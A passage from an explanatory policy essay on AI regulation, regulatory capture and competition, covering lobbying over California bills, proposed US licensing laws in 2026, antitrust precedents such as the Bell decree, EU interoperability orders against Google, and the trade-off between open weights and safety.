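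Licensing need not protect the leading companies if only they have to get a licence. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed licences for "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that such a law would have missed OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT. That is a good objection if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but the same gap would spare newcomers the burden of getting a licence.

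### What studies of capture have found

In January and February 2024, just as Chakravorti's essay appeared, a team led by Kevin Wei interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts industry influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. This definition excludes failed lobbying and bad laws that industry had no part in.

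The researchers held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and members of civil society groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The table lists the channels of influence that interviewees mentioned most often.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
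| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said that AI developers were not seeking regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully, which is no longer true. The other thought that regulatory barriers mattered little compared with the cost of billion-dollar training runs, which is consistent with the comparison of compliance and training costs in the previous section. A former congressional staffer, however, suggested that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices so that competitors have to match them.

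The sample is small, and the counts measure experts' concerns rather than how much influence each channel had. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of articles. But the researchers took 25 of the articles from their own collection on capture, and their mechanisms include breaking existing laws, which is misconduct but not influence over regulation. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of them the readers had no mechanism in common before they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. One tactic on their list, large companies recruiting small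 ones to oppose a rule, does bear on Chakravorti's argument.

### What the companies did

Altman told the Senate that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute points out, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that "we are not certain of this". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

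OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a reversal for the company, doesn't necessarily count against Stigler's theory, because the bill was aimed at the leading companies and would have spared most others. A self-interested incumbent could easily want a licence that keeps rivals out and oppose duties that fall mainly on itself. But capture can then explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, so a better test is whether a company backs rules that would cost its rivals more than they cost the company.

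In October 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, the California law the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

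Amodei's argument is more convincing about start-ups. Their exemption is only partial, but very few of them train frontier models. Sacks's charge is more plausible if the intended victims are other large developers. SB 53 requires a safety framework of the kind Anthropic had already published, so Anthropic had less to do to comply than any large rival without one. That advantage is real, but Anthropic would also have it if it had adopted the practice because it thought it was right and then wanted everyone to follow it.

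Accusations of regulatory capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors who make them are sincere, because the accusation is a convenient argument against any rule.

### How capture can produce weak rules

AI Now considers weak rules the greater danger. It notes that government safety institutes in the United States and Britain developed standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which gave industry expertise the leading role. It also criticises SB 813, a 2025 California bill that would have let AI companies certify their own models as safe and use the certification as a defence against lawsuits. A company would benefit from such a law even without shutting out competitors, because the people harmed by its products would bear the losses.

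Companies can also get weaker rules by playing governments against each other. In *AI Regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe governments that use AI rules to promote national interests and companies that try to exploit this rivalry. Companies can favour countries with lenient rules, which is known as regulatory arbitrage. If governments respond by insisting on their own rules, regulation fragments. Lancieri and colleagues expect some countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs, but they expect high stakes and conflicting interests to push others towards isolation.

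The risk of capture complicates Chakravorti's complaint about the regulatory patchwork. A common standard would be cheaper for small firms, but it would also give lobbyists a single target. A patchwork is harder to capture all at once, though a company with offices in many countries can exploit it more easily than a start-up in one.

### Proposals and powers in late 2026

Congress took up licensing again in 2026. Transformer reported in December that each of the three main bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

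Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman proposed, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A start-up that builds a product on another company's approved model would probably be little affected. The risk is greater for a new developer approaching the frontier, because it couldn't earn anything from its model until the regulator approved it. The effect would depend largely on how the regulator defined "advanced" and whether it had to decide by a deadline.

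Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so new companies would not have to follow rules based on the leading companies' existing practices. But a regulator that can block a model without fixed standards has wide discretion, and companies with staff in Washington are better at dealing with that than newcomers are.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Evaluators would learn a great deal from working beside a company's engineers, but might also come to share their views. Liability is harder on small developers, which a single large claim could bankrupt. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would help keep the current leaders ahead if the limit applied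 to every developer, but would give others time to catch up if it applied only to the most capable models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. Entrants have no duties under the accord, but they could face some if Congress, insurers or large customers later adopted its standards, which would reflect what six very large companies found manageable.

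Officials do not always use their discretion to favour leading companies. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to restrict the models of Anthropic, one of the three leading developers. Stigler's theory would not predict this from a captured government unless a rival had captured it. The order also shows why small firms worry about a government power to block models. Anthropic had other products, large revenues and lawyers to help it through a restriction, while a start-up with a single model might not survive one.

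## Rules and antitrust measures meant to keep the market open

Chakravorti wanted governments to open up the AI market while they regulated it. Sumability's *2023*, a machine-written summary of his 2024 essay, lists several ways to do this. Governments could encourage competition from open-source models, smaller specialised models and rival suppliers of infrastructure. They could also bargain with the leading companies, letting them keep their innovations in exchange for public benefits such as compulsory licensing, which requires a firm to let others use its patents or other intellectual property on set terms.

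On its own, the machine-written summary is weak evidence of what Chakravorti argued. It is credible mainly because he had made similar proposals in 2021. Foreign Policy's editors also credit him with several remedies in *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, but do not list them.

### The proposals of 2021 and Castro's reply

In his 2021 essay for Foreign Policy, which Digital Planet republished, Chakravorti called for more public investment in AI, safeguards against harmful uses, and antitrust enforcement that anticipates problems. He cited estimates of $6 billion for federal AI research and another $3 billion for outside contracts, which he thought were tiny sums compared with Big Tech's. He accepted that governments would still have to rely on these companies to lead AI development.

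Chakravorti proposed a four-step plan in Wired. Antitrust authorities would prepare for several possible futures, including "algorithmic poverty", in which people are not paid for the data used to train the systems that take their jobs. Taxes, subsidies and research grants would steer companies towards useful applications and away from excessive automation. Officials would examine purchases of AI start-ups more closely, even when the two companies did not yet compete. He counted 187 acquisitions by Google in entirely new areas since 2003. Finally, the government would create a "creative commons" for AI research, with pooled user data, open software platforms and free patent licences.

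Castro thought this remedy would do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve, since in his view no company had a monopoly on AI. He thought that acting before there was any misconduct would sacrifice benefits along with risks. Selling to a larger company is one of the main ways start-up investors get their money back, so blocking sales could leave new firms short of funds. Much AI research was also already open. Of the world's top 500 AI patent applicants, 167 were universities or public research organisations, and Google and Facebook had given away the two most popular machine-learning libraries.

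The point about acquisitions is good, although Chakravorti asked for closer scrutiny, not a ban. Castro's historical evidence is weaker. In the 1950s the US Justice Department forced RCA to license its patents, and Japanese colour televisions followed. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made Xerox share its patents, and Xerox eventually lost market share to Canon and Toshiba. Castro feared that Chinese companies would gain in the same way from American AI patents. But in both examples compulsory licensing let competitors into a market, as Chakravorti wanted, and Castro objects that those competitors were foreign. Chinese developers now publish the best open-weight models, and they reached that position without a compulsory licensing order.

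### The Bell decree

Chakravorti cites as a precedent a settlement with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly under AT&T. The government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement in which a firm accepts obligations to end a case against it. Bell stayed intact, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge and keep out of every business except telecommunications.

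In Wired, Chakravorti wrote that the decree led to the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, but the first two came before the decree. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, date the transistor to 1947 and the solar cell to 1954. In his Foreign Policy essay, Chakravorti claims only that the decree led to a burst of innovation in several sectors, which is closer to what they found.

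The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. To estimate its effect, Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents held by other organisations. They matched each Bell patent with others from the same year and technology class that had the same number of citations up to 1949. They then counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group, because anyone who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it.

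Bell's patents and the other group were cited at similar rates until 1954. Bell's patents were cited more from 1955, when companies could already anticipate the settlement, and the gap closed around 1960 as the patents expired. The increase was 17 per cent, or about 1,000 extra citations. This is modest in absolute terms, as a Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year instead of the roughly 0.115 it would otherwise have received.

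Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Their citations of Bell's patents rose by 32 per cent, against about 6 per cent for everyone else. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with Bell, cited Bell's patents no more than before. A general boom in electronics is therefore an unlikely explanation, since these three companies would have shared in it.

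There was no such increase in telecommunications equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit, although 42 per cent of Bell's patents belonged there. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so competitors could use the patents but had almost no one to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues' published version (2020) also finds a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

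Bell had proposed the patent licences itself. In 1954, after the Attorney General asked for concessions "with no real injury", it sent the Justice Department a list on which compulsory licensing was the only major item. AT&T's shares beat the market by about 11 per cent around the time of the talks, and a House subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit". This part of the precedent is awkward for anyone who hopes to bargain with AI companies, because a dominant firm will offer whatever it can most easily give up.

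The government broke up the Bell System in 1984. Telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19 per cent, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. But researchers who studied the breakup warn in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech, We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) that breakups can be enormously costly, and that governments should use them only when nothing cheaper would bring the same benefits.

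### What AI companies would have to share

Patents are probably the wrong thing to demand from AI companies. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it without needing an antitrust ruling. The scarce assets are compute, data, trained weights (a model's parameters) and the people who know how to produce them.

Any number of companies can use the same weights, data or patents at once, but an hour on a chip can go to only one developer. An order to share compute would therefore have to set who comes first and at what price. The law journal article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* calls for "compute neutrality", with limits on suppliers' deals and, as a last resort, a nationalised supply.

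An AI company forced to license its newest weights would be giving up its main product, with no guaranteed return. Bell, by contrast, gave up patents in many industries where it did not compete, and regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, which helps explain why it kept up its research. An order covering only older models would hurt AI companies less, but it would also achieve less, because open-weight developers already offer models about six months behind the frontier.

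Data are the most likely counterpart to Bell's patents. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* names data as one of three chokepoints in AI and calls for access on equal terms. Staff cannot be licensed like patents, but governments can make it easier for them to change jobs. The Roosevelt Institute (2024) argues that innovation depends not only on incentives but also on know-how moving between organisations, which has received too little attention in antitrust.

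### Separation, neutrality and public options

Narechania and Sitaraman expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage is done, and they borrow many of their tools from the law of railways, telephones and electricity. Structural separation would stop a company from operating at several layers of the AI supply chain, for example by selling both cloud computing and models. Non-discrimination rules would make a supplier offer rivals the same terms as its own products. Interoperability rules would let customers and new firms switch between suppliers, and a public option would give them a state-run alternative.

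Structural separation directly addresses the problem that made the Bell decree fail. A cloud company that owned no models would have little reason to favour one developer over another. But integration can create competition. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own AI chips challenge Nvidia's near-monopoly, and a strict separation rule might have kept Google from making them.

The 2023 draft by Narechania and Sitaraman also lists entry restrictions and licensing requirements among the possible tools. Utility law often combines limits on entry with price controls so that the protected company cannot exploit its position. Without price controls, the restrictions would entrench incumbents, as Chakravorti feared.

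The Open Markets Institute made a similar argument before Chakravorti published his. Its November 2023 report, *AI in the Public Interest*, argued that a handful of companies were using existing monopolies to take control of AI. Tech Policy Press' essay *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* similarly warns that safety rules which ignore monopoly could regulate "smaller players out of existence". It adds that breaking up concentrated power would make safety rules more effective, because companies would be less able to evade or distort them. Chakravorti treats competition policy mostly as a way to offset the side effects of regulation, whereas the institute thinks regulation will fail without it.

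### The case for leaving the market alone

If market power did appear in AI, Goldstein and Salib would recommend doing "nothing, at least for now". They accept that monopolies raise prices and lower quality. But the prospect of temporary monopoly profits also encourages companies to invest in research, which is why governments grant patents. Goldstein and Salib think price and quality controls would be especially harmful because they would reduce the reward for building a better model in an industry that is already innovating quickly.

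The International Center for Law & Economics makes a similar argument about partnerships. Start-ups need money and cloud computing, which large companies supply, so threatening such deals could remove some of the competition that regulators hope to protect. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage, and would instead strengthen intellectual property rights so that creators can charge for the material AI companies use. That would add another fixed cost for developers, which the richest could pay most easily.

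These objections are persuasive against price controls on models, where several companies compete and prices have fallen quickly. They are weaker against rules on distribution. A phone maker that has to let a rival's assistant work properly on its phones loses some of its advantage, but it can still profit from having the better assistant.

### What authorities had done by late 2026

American judges have been unwilling to break up technology companies. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the FTC had lost all three of their attempts by September 2026, and trials of Amazon and Apple were still to come.

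The case that bears most on AI concerns Google's search engine. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Its remedies order of September 2025 banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's Gemini assistant, and required Google to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay for a prominent place on other companies' devices. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (July 2026) reported that enforcers wanted the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. In a filing quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state governments argue that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct. Google has also appealed, and both sides asked for a hearing as early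 as 9 December.

The European Commission went further on AI assistants on 16 July 2026, when it issued two binding decisions under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that rival assistants must get the same access to Android features as Google's own, so that a user can wake one by voice and have it book a taxi through another app. Google must also sell anonymised search data, at a price set by formula, to other search engines and to chatbots that offer search. It must start sharing the data in January 2027, and users should see the changes to Android from July.

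This pairing avoids the main weakness of the Bell decree, which gave competitors the technology but left them unable to connect their telephones. Access to Android may still be less open than it sounds. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that Google will run the certification scheme that covers five of the features.

Google sued in September and asked an EU court to suspend the orders. It argues that Android is already open and that the data rules lack adequate safeguards and user consent, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies that would receive the data. OpenAI is one of the three leading developers, so the data-sharing order could strengthen one incumbent against another while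 doing little to help start-ups.

On 25 January 2024, the day Chakravorti's essay appeared, the FTC demanded information from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic about their deals with one another. FTC staff reported a year later that such partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing power and talent, but did not conclude that any of them broke the law. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so the EU's merger rules did not apply. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI providers in WhatsApp.

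The FTC's case against Meta supports Chakravorti's wish for earlier review. The agency is trying to revive a lawsuit over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* covers the business lobby's attempt to stop the appeal. After more than a decade, a court would have to guess how either app would have fared alone, and separating them from Meta would be much harder than blocking the purchases would have been.

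Governments have also begun to pay for compute, a more specific form of the public investment in AI that Chakravorti called for in 2021. In January 2024 the United States started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time. A federal task force had estimated that the full programme would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is less than half the cost of one billion-dollar training run. Canada set aside C$2 billion for AI compute in 2024, and in 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund of public and private money for very large AI computing centres.

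These sums could support much university research and many specialised models, but they would not buy a lasting place at the frontier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants a larger, shared research commons with frontier-scale compute. Spending more would not necessarily reduce concentration. When a group of senators proposed $32 billion for AI in 2024, the Open Markets Institute objected in *Senator Schumer's New AI Roadmap Falls Short* that the money might end up with the same corporations. A programme that rents its computers from Amazon or Microsoft also gives them new business. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* therefore favours publicly owned cloud infrastructure.

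### Open weights and safety

The summary of Chakravorti's essay lists competition from open models as the first remedy, and it needs no court order and little public money. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any other company can use the model without paying to train it. The developer cannot take the weights back, so a start-up can build on them without fearing that a supplier will raise the price or cut it off.

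People worried about safety object that nobody can recall the copies of a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) counts open weights among the trends that make AI harder for regulators to see and control, and that could lead to irreversible harm. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether a model good enough to discover new drugs should be open, since it might also help somebody make an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn of the opposite danger, that keeping models closed could concentrate power to a degree "never before seen in the history of capitalism".

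Some critics of Big Tech doubt that openness would spread power far. *Open for Business* (2023) describes companies that use "open" AI to set technical standards and benefit from outsiders' unpaid work. Scott (2026) insists that open weights are not open source. Others can run and adapt a model with only its weights, but they also need the training data and code to reproduce it. Narechania and Sitaraman devote a section of their article to the "false promise" of open-source competition. Still, the weights are enough for a start-up that only wants to avoid depending on OpenAI.

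Governments could try to protect both competition and safety by requiring companies to license powerful weights, but only to vetted competitors. A regulator could then withdraw access after an accident, but it would also decide who could compete, and small firms might struggle to meet its security requirements. Delaying publication would give developers time to test a model and prepare defences, but a model that can help build a weapon today can still do so next year. Competition and safety conflict least for the specialised models that Chakravorti also wanted to encourage, because a model that only reads invoices or X-rays gives a small company something to sell and is of little use to anyone planning an attack.
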